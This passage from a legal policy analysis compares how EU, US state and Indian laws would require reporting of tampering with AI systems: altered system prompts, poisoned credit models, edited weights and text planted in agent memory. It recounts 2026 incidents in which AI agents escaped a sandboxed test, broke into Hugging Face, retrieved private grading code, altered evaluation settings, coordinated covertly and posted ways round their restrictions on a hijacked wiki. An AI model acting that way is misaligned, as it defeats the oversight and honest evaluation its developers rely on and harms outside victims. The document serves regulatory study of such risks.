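### Is a model's behavior a "function"?

The simplest argument that tampering can be a severe incident is that a system prompt or a set of weights is important data, because the product's answers depend on it. If someone rewrites it without authorization, the product has failed to protect its integrity. This argument doesn't depend on the word "function".

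A court might decide that "data" means only the data users entrust to a product. The argument would then depend on "functions", which the Act doesn't define. The European Commission's draft said, in its discussion of remote processing, that functions are not limited to a product's core purpose, and it gave file synchronization and software updates as examples. If those are functions, so is answering questions or writing code. It is less clear whether the function has lost its integrity when a chatbot still answers every question but slants some of the answers. A security engineer would probably say it has, because an unauthorized person has changed how the chatbot works.

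The best argument against this comes from the Act's preamble. It describes severe incidents as those that affect a manufacturer's development, production or maintenance in a way that could increase the "cybersecurity risk" to users or others. The Act defines that risk as the potential for loss or disruption. A coding assistant altered to write insecure code clearly creates such a risk, but a chatbot that repeats a political slogan may not. But a preamble can only help a court interpret an article, not override it, and the severity test in Article 14 contains no such limit.

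Both readings are interpretations, and official guidance doesn't appear to settle which is correct. Orrick reports that the Commission has left the Cyber Resilience Act's relationship with the EU AI Act to possible future guidance.

### An altered coding extension

The attack on Amazon Q happened in July 2025, more than a year before the reporting duties began, but it shows how they work. Programmers download the extension and run it on their own computers, and the Act covers this kind of software. The extension's code is public, but that would probably not exempt it, because open-source software can count as commercial when its maker uses it to earn money from other services. This extension connects programmers to Amazon, which sells cloud computing.

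The incident would almost certainly have counted as severe under the Act. The preamble gives the example of an attacker who "has successfully introduced malicious code into the release channel" for security updates. The intruder wrote the destructive instruction in plain language, which a lawyer might argue is not code, but also altered the script that packaged the extension. The Act covers the "introduction or execution" of malicious code, so AWS's defense that a syntax error stopped the inserted code from running wouldn't help.

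AWS removed the code on July 18. If it understood then what it was removing, it would have had to send an early warning by July 19 and a fuller notification by July 21, two days before the first news story. It would also have had to tell affected users, although the Act does not set a deadline in hours for that.

A subtler attacker might have added only a sentence telling the assistant to recommend a particular supplier's software. Because this would involve no malicious code, the duty to report would depend on whether the assistant's instructions count as important data or its recommendations count as an important function.

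### The four scenarios

| Scenario | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** Political claim added to a chatbot's system prompt | Report, if the chatbot is a cloud service or part of another covered service | Arguable if the chatbot has a downloadable app; otherwise no report |
| **B.** Poisoned credit-scoring model | A bank follows a separate financial law; other lenders probably don't have to report | Probably no report by the lender |
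| **C.** Edited weights of an unreleased model | Probably a report, if the developer also sells hosted AI | No report unless the attack also threatens a released product |
| **D.** Text planted in a company agent's memory | Report on a literal reading, but doubtful in practice | Possibly a report, as an exploited vulnerability |

In **Scenario A**, NIS2 differs most from the laws discussed earlier. A provider that NIS2 covers as a cloud service would have to report the altered prompt even if it removed the political claim within minutes, because the integrity threshold, unlike the outage thresholds, has no minimum duration.

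In **Scenario B**, the reporting duty depends largely on who operates the model. EU banks report cyber incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which takes precedence over NIS2 for financial companies. DORA also protects the integrity of data, but a bank has to report only "major" incidents, and it could again argue that this one was not major because its overall error rate rose only slightly. A lender that takes no deposits is generally not a bank under EU law and may fall outside both laws.

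If the lender rents the model from a vendor that hosts it, the vendor may be a cloud provider. Suppose the vendor serves ten lenders and the attacker poisons the model for one of them. If the vendor suspects an attack, the number of affected users does not matter. If it suspects an accident, whether it must report depends on who the "users" are. If they are the lenders, the attack has affected 10% of them, so the vendor must report it. If they are the applicants and the ten lenders are of similar size, the targeted group is only about 0.5% of all applicants, far below the threshold.

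In **Scenario C**, the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't apply because nobody has put the model on the market. Under NIS2, the weights of an unreleased model may not yet be "related" to the cloud service the developer sells, so the special integrity thresholds may not apply either. But the implementing regulation also treats an incident as significant when a suspected attacker gains unauthorized access that could severely disrupt the company's operations. This rule could apply here because someone who can change the unreleased model can often reach the current one too. The incident would also exceed the €500,000 limit if the developer had to repeat much of the training, though probably not if it could restore a clean copy.

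**Scenario D** exposes a weakness in NIS2's thresholds. Read literally, they make one malicious note in one customer's AI memory a significant incident for a cloud provider, just like an altered prompt that reaches millions. Authorities are unlikely to want a separate report for each note. Providers could also argue that a company promoting itself through a "Summarize with AI" button is pushy rather than malicious.

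The Cyber Resilience Act may handle this better if the assistant is a product under the Act. Once the manufacturer had reliable evidence that a malicious actor had used the flaw that lets a web link write to memory, it could report the flaw as an actively exploited vulnerability. One report would cover thousands of altered memories, and a final report would be due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

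## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

The laws discussed so far apply to AI systems only because those systems hold data or run as software. Three US states also regulate the most capable AI models directly, and all three list unauthorized modification of a model's weights among the events a developer may have to report. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that December and a rewritten version in March 2026. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call this a significant step beyond the other two laws in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

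The laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. All frontier developers must report incidents, but some other duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million.

### Four kinds of incident

A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" involving one of its models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California act in a database of AI policy, lists four kinds:

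- Someone accesses, modifies or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and does harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

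A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

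New York's *S. 8828*, the 2026 rewrite of the RAISE Act, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define a critical safety incident in the same words. The laws differ mainly in their procedures, which Latham & Watkins compares in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting duty starts** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
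| **Deadline** | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that it occurred |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| **Public records requests** | Reports exempt | Reports exempt | Reports exempt |
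| **First anonymized annual summary** | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In New York and Illinois, all frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so.

All three laws also require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but only for critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer finds that someone has altered its weights in a way that could soon kill a person. The clause on weights does not yet apply because nobody has been hurt, so on a literal reading the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply either.

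A report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and, in California and New York, whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The agencies may pass reports to other parts of government, but the laws do not require them to warn other developers. A company that bought training data from the same compromised supplier as the reporting developer might learn of the attack only from an anonymized annual summary, if at all.

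### How the clause on weights became narrower

SB 53 originally covered tampering even if it hurt nobody. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes the July 8 version of the bill. That version classified any unauthorized access to, modification of or copying of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, which the developer would have had to report to the attorney general within 15 days.

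According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly amended the bill on July 17, September 2 and September 5. One amendment added the condition that someone must die or suffer bodily injury. On September 11, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill again and listed changes that had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". One change limited some kinds of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". Others removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while the AI developer Anthropic supported it. The Assembly passed it on September 12 by 59 votes to 7.

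The final wording is slightly ambiguous. The words about death or injury follow "exfiltration", so a lawyer could argue that they limit only exfiltration and that a harmless modification would still count as an incident. That argument would be hard to win, because the committee described the change as a limit on whole categories of incident.

The clause on deception changed differently over the same months. In July it had no condition about harm or risk. By September it required the deception to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, but still did not require injury. The September version therefore covered a dangerous model that had not yet hurt anyone if the model had deceived its developer, but not if a person had secretly altered it. Secret alteration seems no less of a warning than deception.

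An early version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, required reports of a "safety incident", which included unauthorized access to a model's weights and the critical failure of controls, "including controls limiting the ability to modify a frontier model". The incident had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage), but no one had to have been hurt. A National Law Review summary of the version the legislature passed in June 2025 contains the same clause.

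Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after the legislature had agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that she had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Legislators kept their 72-hour deadline and the duty to report on a reasonable belief that an incident had happened. But the rewritten act repealed the clause about failed controls and adopted California's four kinds of incident. New York will therefore get reports sooner than California, but about the same narrow set of events.

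New York can still widen that set without a new statute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the new state office may impose additional reporting requirements through its own rules. The office could therefore require developers to report altered weights before anyone is hurt, although a developer might challenge such a rule in court as an attempt to restore what the legislature repealed. The earlier wording is also before Congress in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act*, which contains the clause on weights without the injury condition.

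### What the clause leaves out

The clause covers only model weights, even when somebody is hurt. All three laws give "model weight" its usual technical meaning, which leaves out system prompts, stored memories, the documents a model searches and the tools it uses. If an intruder added a sentence to a medical chatbot's system prompt telling it to recommend ten times the usual dose, a patient who followed this advice could die, but the weights would be unchanged.

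It is less clear whether data poisoning counts as an unauthorized modification of the weights. Poisoned data changes the weights, and nobody authorized the change the attacker wanted. But the developer ran the training and meant to update the weights, so it could argue that it authorized every modification and that only the data was bad. That reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. Either way, the developer would have to report the poisoning only after an injury.

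The injury condition also makes the clause hard to apply, because the developer may never hear of the injury. For example, an intruder might edit a frontier model's weights, and three months later a hospital's software built on that model might recommend a treatment that harms a patient. The hospital might not tell the developer about the injury. The developer would know about the edit, but it would have to file a report only once it learned of the injury and had reason to connect the two.

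The condition depends more on the type of harm than on its size. A minor injury to one person meets it, but a $900 million fraud carried out with the help of an altered model would not. The fraud would also not count as a catastrophe under these laws, because the loss is below $1 billion.

### Describing protection without reporting its failure

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes by insiders or outsiders. New York's law has the same requirement, and Illinois's will from 2028. However, developers do not have to tell the public if those protections fail.

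Authorities could learn of tampering in other ways. Large developers must send each state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A summary might cover an altered model if the company decides the alteration affects that risk. California and Illinois also protect certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's RAISE Act has no such protection.

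Illinois's audits may be more useful. From 2028, an auditor must check whether each large developer complies with the framework requirements, and must have access to the material reasonably needed to do so. An auditor who asked how the developer protects its weights could discover that somebody had changed them. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but may remove details to protect its cybersecurity. Those details would likely include any description of a successful intrusion.

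### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

An incident in July 2026 tested how much these definitions cover. On July 16, Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that agents built on its models were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online and then broke into Hugging Face.

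METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) that on July 19 five agents had also run commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

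This was misconduct by AI agents, not an outsider's tampering with a model. Changing evaluation settings is still an integrity problem, because it can mislead a developer about what its models do. But it is not in itself a behavioral compromise, because those settings don't determine how a model answers its users.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a sort that hadn't occurred, which left deception. They went through that clause element by element:

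| Element | For reporting | Against reporting |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen information | They may simply have used every available means, and it was not publicly known whether they hid what they did |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit it | OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a set task, not to provoke an attack on a real company | The agents acted during a test of their hacking ability |
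| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | More capable autonomous hacking can have worse consequences | Most improvements in AI have that effect, and this attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage |

They thought the second element was arguably met and the third was the hardest to satisfy. Their doubts about the third may be too strong, because the clause requires evidence of greater risk, not catastrophic damage. SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control among the ways a model can cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI's agents did both.

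Later findings also strengthen the case on the first element. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from each other had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not approved. That looks like getting around a control, though a lawyer could still argue that using an unapproved channel isn't the same as deceiving anyone.

Of the three laws, only California's was in force at the time, and OpenAI's lawyers could probably have defended either answer under it. This ambiguity supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism. A developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the public is at greater risk, until someone investigates. They argue that incident reports should produce this information, so the duty to report shouldn't depend on a company already having it.

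A mandatory report might not have added much in any case. A short statement with a date could comply with SB 53 without including what Arnold and Llerena wanted to know: how secure the test environment was, how OpenAI detected the breach and how quickly it warned those affected.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). So a state can act against a developer without a mandatory incident report, but it has to learn of the incident another way. Here the victim was another company, which detected and announced the attack. If someone alters a model inside a developer's own systems, there may be no outside victim to detect the change and announce it.

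### The case for a high threshold

The July 2025 version of SB 53 was too broad. It covered any unauthorized access or modification, however trivial. A researcher who fine-tuned a copy of a model without a manager's approval and deleted it that afternoon would have caused a reportable incident. It also covered all of a large developer's general-purpose models, including any whose weights the developer gives away. Thousands of people might download such a model and alter it in breach of its license, which is arguably an unauthorized modification. The developer would have had to report every case it discovered.

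A high threshold also suits the purpose of these laws. California's legislature wanted to alert officials to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. The state's Office of Emergency Services would have little use for frequent reports about employees with the wrong file permissions.

These are good reasons to exclude trivial changes and copies that the developer doesn't control, but much weaker reasons to wait until somebody is hurt. An intruder who rewrites the weights of an unreleased frontier model has done something far more serious than an employee with the wrong permissions, yet the enacted clause treats the two alike. Reports are also unlikely to become a burden once trivial cases are excluded, because few companies train models this large and each report can be a few sentences long. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that laws requiring so little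 information can reasonably cover more kinds of event.

New York's 2025 text was a compromise between the two, because it required evidence of increased risk but no injury. However, a company might not know what counts as "demonstrable evidence" of such a risk. Hochul's complaint about specificity was about the whole bill, but it fits this phrase well. The legislature could have defined the phrase or listed examples. Instead it adopted California's clause, which is clearer mainly because it covers much less.

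### The four scenarios

The three laws give the same answers, so the verdicts below apply to all of them.

**Scenario A**, the political claim added to a chatbot's system prompt, requires no report. A system prompt is not part of the model's weights, and a slanted answer about politics causes no bodily injury. None of the laws defines "loss of control", so someone could argue that a developer loses control of its chatbot when another person rewrites the instructions, but the incident would still have to cause death or injury. The two changes to Grok's prompt in 2025 would not have been reportable under these laws.

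**Scenario B**, the poisoned credit-scoring model, falls even further outside these laws. A model that scores loan applications is not general-purpose and takes far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the lender isn't a frontier developer. Even if it were, the roughly 140 additional wrong decisions deprived people of loans and did not harm their health.

In **Scenario D**, someone plants text in the memory of a company's agent. The company using the agent is unlikely to be a frontier developer. Even if the agent's provider is a frontier developer, it has no duty to report, because the planted text is not part of the model's weights and the resulting harm, an overpriced cloud contract, is not a bodily injury.

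These laws seem to be aimed at cases like **Scenario C**, in which a frontier developer knows that an attacker has changed the weights of its frontier model. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required the developer to report this within 15 days. New York's 2025 text probably would have required a report within 72 hours, since an intruder's ability to alter such a model is fair evidence of increased risk. The enacted laws do not require a report if nobody has been hurt.

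The clause on deception may be an exception, because it doesn't require an injury and the intruder might have trained the model to deceive its developer. But the developer doesn't yet know what the edit does, and the sensible way to find out is to run tests designed to make the model reveal any hidden deception. The clause excludes deception that appears in such tests. A developer could therefore confirm that an intruder had trained its model to deceive it and still have nothing to report, as long as the model had deceived it only during testing.

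## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The three state laws cover only tampering with a model's weights, and only if it injures someone. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly mentions data poisoning in its rules on how companies must build their systems, but its reporting duties are in other articles and mostly depend on harm.

### A duty to resist poisoning, and a duty to report harm

Article 15(5) of the Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include those that score people's credit, screen job applicants or help run power grids. These systems must withstand attempts by unauthorized third parties to "alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, the system's provider, usually the company that developed it, must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. Model poisoning here means tampering with ready-made components used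 in training.

This is close to a description of behavioral compromise. It also goes further than the SEC's rule, which doesn't require a company to look for tampering. However, the words "third parties" may exclude a provider's own employees, and Article 15(5) doesn't require the provider to tell anyone when its defenses fail.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

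- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Suppose a provider finds that an intruder has poisoned its recruitment model and repairs the model before it rejects anyone. Article 15(5) is meant to stop this kind of attack, but Article 73 does not require the provider to report it.

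### How the Commission reads the reporting duty

The European Commission explained its reading of these terms in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the Commission consulted the public on the draft from September 26 to November 7, 2025. The draft leaves several examples blank, and a final version may differ.

Article 73 has little practical effect yet. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, which were due to start in August 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives December 2, 2027 as the start date for one of them, a requirement to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably can't apply to credit scoring until the rules defining those systems take effect.

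The draft gives "malfunction" and "indirectly" broad meanings. Its examples of malfunction include a significant drop in accuracy and unexpected behavior, so most tampering that changes what a system does would qualify. A system indirectly causes harm if it misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis, or if it wrongly marks a loan applicant as unreliable and the lender then refuses the loan.

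The harm itself is harder to establish. The draft describes Article 73 as an early warning system, but nobody has to report an altered model that hasn't yet hurt anyone, even though reporting it then would provide the earliest warning. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action from them. That is a fair reason to leave out small faults, but an authority could act on a report of a poisoned model, for instance by asking other providers whether they had bought the same data.

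### Scenario B and fundamental rights

Scenario B, the poisoned credit-scoring model, could realistically be reported only as a breach of fundamental rights. Under the draft, such a breach is reportable only if it interferes with those rights significantly and "on a large scale". One of the draft's examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people who have names from a certain region or live in certain neighborhoods. Another is a model whose use of postcodes leads it to systematically reject applicants from mostly minority neighborhoods.

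Scenario B is similar to these examples but milder, because the model makes more errors about the group but doesn't exclude it. The poisoning caused about 140 additional wrong decisions among the group's 700 applicants. The draft gives no number for "large scale", so a lender could argue that 140 people at one company are too few. An authority could answer that the poisoning led to wrong decisions for one in five of the group's applicants. The authority's argument seems stronger if the group is defined by ethnicity or sex, but if it is defined by a recent house move, there may be no breach of equality law to report.

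The lender might also argue that the attacker, not the lender, discriminated. This defense is weak because EU equality law can treat a practice as discriminatory without any intent to discriminate.

The AI Act suits poisoned data better than CIRCIA, the US law on critical infrastructure, in one respect. A malfunction counts whatever its cause, so the lender doesn't need to know whether someone attacked the model. If the events in the example timeline took place in 2028, the lender would have strong evidence on October 20 that its model had treated one group unfairly, and would have 15 days, until November 4, to report it. An authority might argue for an earlier deadline, because a review on September 15 had already found fewer approvals in the group.

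Article 73 also protects evidence. Until a provider has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft gives overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples. The lender should therefore keep the old model and the suspect batch of data when it switches to the repaired model. The rule would have applied too late to preserve January's access logs.

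A lender that rents the model is a "deployer" under the Act. It must inform the vendor and then the authorities "immediately", which the draft defines as within 24 hours. Banks already report major incidents under the financial law DORA, and the draft limits their AI Act reports about credit-scoring systems to breaches of fundamental rights. A bank could therefore decide that Scenario B was not major under DORA and still have to report it under the AI Act.

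### The most capable models and the code of practice

Under a separate duty in Article 55(1)(c), companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws.

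This duty already applies, unlike the one for high-risk systems. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Article 55 doesn't define "serious incident". The draft guidance notes that Article 3(49) defines the term only for AI systems, meaning finished products, not for the models inside them. The guidance refers model providers to the Commission's guidelines and to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments published in July 2025.

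Signing the code is voluntary. As the law firm page act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept the code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has the duty in Article 55, but it can choose another way to meet it and isn't bound by the code's deadlines for a first report:

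| Deadline | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of model weights and cyberattacks |
| 10 days | A person's death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights |

After its first report on a serious incident, a company must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must give the incident's start and end dates, or its best estimates, which helps with poisoned data because nobody may know when the poisoning began. It must also include any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses, but a near miss alone doesn't require a report.

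### Do altered weights or prompts count?

Three of the four deadlines cover the same harms as Article 3(49). The five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which need not injure anyone, damage property or violate anyone's rights, so it is the part of the code most likely to cover tampering.

The code mentions the removal of weights but not their alteration. California's legislators listed access, modification and exfiltration separately, so a lawyer could argue that the code's omission of modification was deliberate. The required contents of the final report support this narrow reading. The report must describe the model outputs that led to the incident, which makes more sense for an attack carried out by a model than for tampering with the model itself.

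The broader reading seems better to me because "including" introduces examples and leaves room for others. An outsider who breaks in and rewrites the weights has carried out a cyberattack. Stealing weights is also an attack on a model, and it doesn't require the model's outputs either. It would be strange to require reports of copied weights but not of secretly replaced ones.

An employee who edits the weights without permission is a harder case, since many people wouldn't call that a cyberattack. Changes to system prompts are harder still, because Article 55 and the code concern the model, and a system prompt is part of the product around it. If an outsider broke into a provider's systems to change a prompt, the break-in might be serious enough to report, but an unapproved edit by an employee, like the one to Grok in February 2025, probably would not be.

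A company that hasn't signed the code could also argue that "serious incident" should mean the same thing throughout the Act, so a breach without any of the four harms in Article 3(49) doesn't qualify. The Commission could answer that the definition covers only AI systems, but the wording of Article 55 doesn't settle the matter.

### The German wiki

On September 4, 2026, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a 25-year-old German website for programmers. Benton (2026) reported in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* that the agents had permission to read the site but exploited a web request to write on it. In May and June they left more than 18,000 posts, which included answers to test questions and ways to get around their restrictions.

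The agents attacked the integrity of a website. Nobody had altered the agents' weights or instructions, so this was not a clear behavioral compromise, although the posts could influence other agents that read them. OpenAI called the attack misalignment, meaning the agents behaved in ways their developer did not intend, and said the industry had no "clear standard for how to report misalignment".

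News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki episode to the EU. Asked about the wiki on September 7, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, "We have indeed received an incident report", according to *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website* and The Next Web both described it as a report about the wiki. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, said OpenAI had reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face but not the wiki episode. Regnier's quote doesn't identify the incident, so it fits either account.

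If OpenAI did file a report on the wiki, nobody has said which legal obligation it was meant to satisfy, according to The Next Web, and Regnier wouldn't say when it arrived. The five-day deadline fits best because the agents got past the site's controls. OpenAI could argue that posts on a dormant wiki are not a serious breach, since the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the wiki for weeks before the company commented publicly. If the five-day deadline applied, a report first sent in September would probably have been late.

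Euractiv also asked about a third episode, in which researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about it but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had looked for security flaws to exploit. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" narrowly. A narrow reading is possible because the law doesn't clearly say how serious an incident must be.

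### Models that are not yet on the market

The Hugging Face attack was serious by almost any measure, and breaking into another company fits the code's reference to cyberattacks. The legal dispute is about the models involved.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the Centre for European Policy, that it probably fell outside the reporting duty because OpenAI was running an internal test with an unreleased model. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Küsters reads Article 55(1)(c) as applying only to models already on the market.

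The Act's definitions support Küsters. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On that reading, Article 55 doesn't cover an unreleased research model, however capable it is.

Arnold and Llerena describe the agents in the Hugging Face case as running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI was the provider of at least one covered model involved. The reporting duty would then depend on which models were in the test, and an attack by unreleased models alone could fall outside it. OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model was mainly responsible and that Article 2(8) exempts the testing.

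The other, weaker answer is that the agents reached the real internet, and Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, but OpenAI had meant to keep its agents offline.

The code offers some support for a wider duty, since act legal describes its reporting commitments as covering a model's entire lifecycle, including before deployment. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act to activities that the Act exempts. On the text alone, Küsters has the stronger case for incidents that involve only unreleased models. He also points out that this exemption is a problem because companies run their most demanding tests before release, when they are likely to discover the most dangerous behavior. He compares this unfavorably with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights too.

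*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and of Anthropic, whose model attacked three outside organizations during testing. The investigations could begin in December 2026 or be delayed until January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Assessing risk is a separate duty from reporting incidents, so even a finding against the companies might not settle whether they had to report.

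OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident, while California officials said it didn't meet their state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. GovAI criticizes the EU rules for not requiring an independent investigation after a report. The AI Office can ask for more information, and has done so, but it starts from the company's own account.

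### A chatbot, an unreleased model and an agent's memory

**Scenario C**, in which someone alters the weights of an unreleased frontier model, is harder than the Hugging Face case because no released model is involved. A developer that has signed the code and believes an outsider got in should probably report within five days, because the code covers the whole lifecycle. A developer that wanted to stay quiet could rely on Küsters's argument about the market, and might well win. The analysis would change if the intruder had also reached a model already on sale, or if the developer had released the altered model before anyone noticed the edit.

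Article 73 is unlikely to apply to **Scenario A**, in which a political claim is added to a chatbot's system prompt. The Act treats systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, but the intent that matters is the provider's, not an intruder's. An operator that rents its model from another company usually isn't the model's provider, so Article 55 doesn't apply to it either. A company that runs both the model and the chatbot might have to report a serious break-in, but probably not an employee's unapproved edit.

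**Scenario D**, in which someone plants text in the memory of a company's agent, probably requires no report. An agent that compares cloud providers isn't a high-risk system, and the harm is an overpriced contract. The draft guidance judges serious harm to property mainly by whether the owner can still use it for its purpose, and the company can still use the cloud service it bought.

An altered memory in a patient's health assistant could cause much worse harm. But if the assistant is a medical device, the AI Act limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights, so medical device law would govern any report of the patient's injury.

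## Rules and bills that name attacks on AI: India and the US Congress

India has required companies to report attacks on AI systems since mid-2022, even when no data is stolen and no one is hurt. In the US, members of Congress have proposed several bills that would cover some of the same attacks, but none has passed.

### The last item on India's list

India's rule comes from CERT-In, the national agency that responds to cyberattacks. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) list 20 kinds of incident that organizations must report. The last covers "attacks or malicious/ suspicious activities" affecting systems, servers, software or applications "related to Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning".

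The duty applies to companies of every kind, as well as data centers, online intermediaries and government bodies. They must report within six hours of noticing an incident or being told of it. The directions set no minimum for the harm done, the money lost or the number of people affected.

CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022), published a month later, describe attackers who use "deceptive data, environment manipulation etc." to corrupt a model so that it behaves erroneously. Using deceptive data this way is data poisoning, and a model corrupted by it is behaviorally compromised. No US or EU reporting duty comes as close to naming this kind of compromise.

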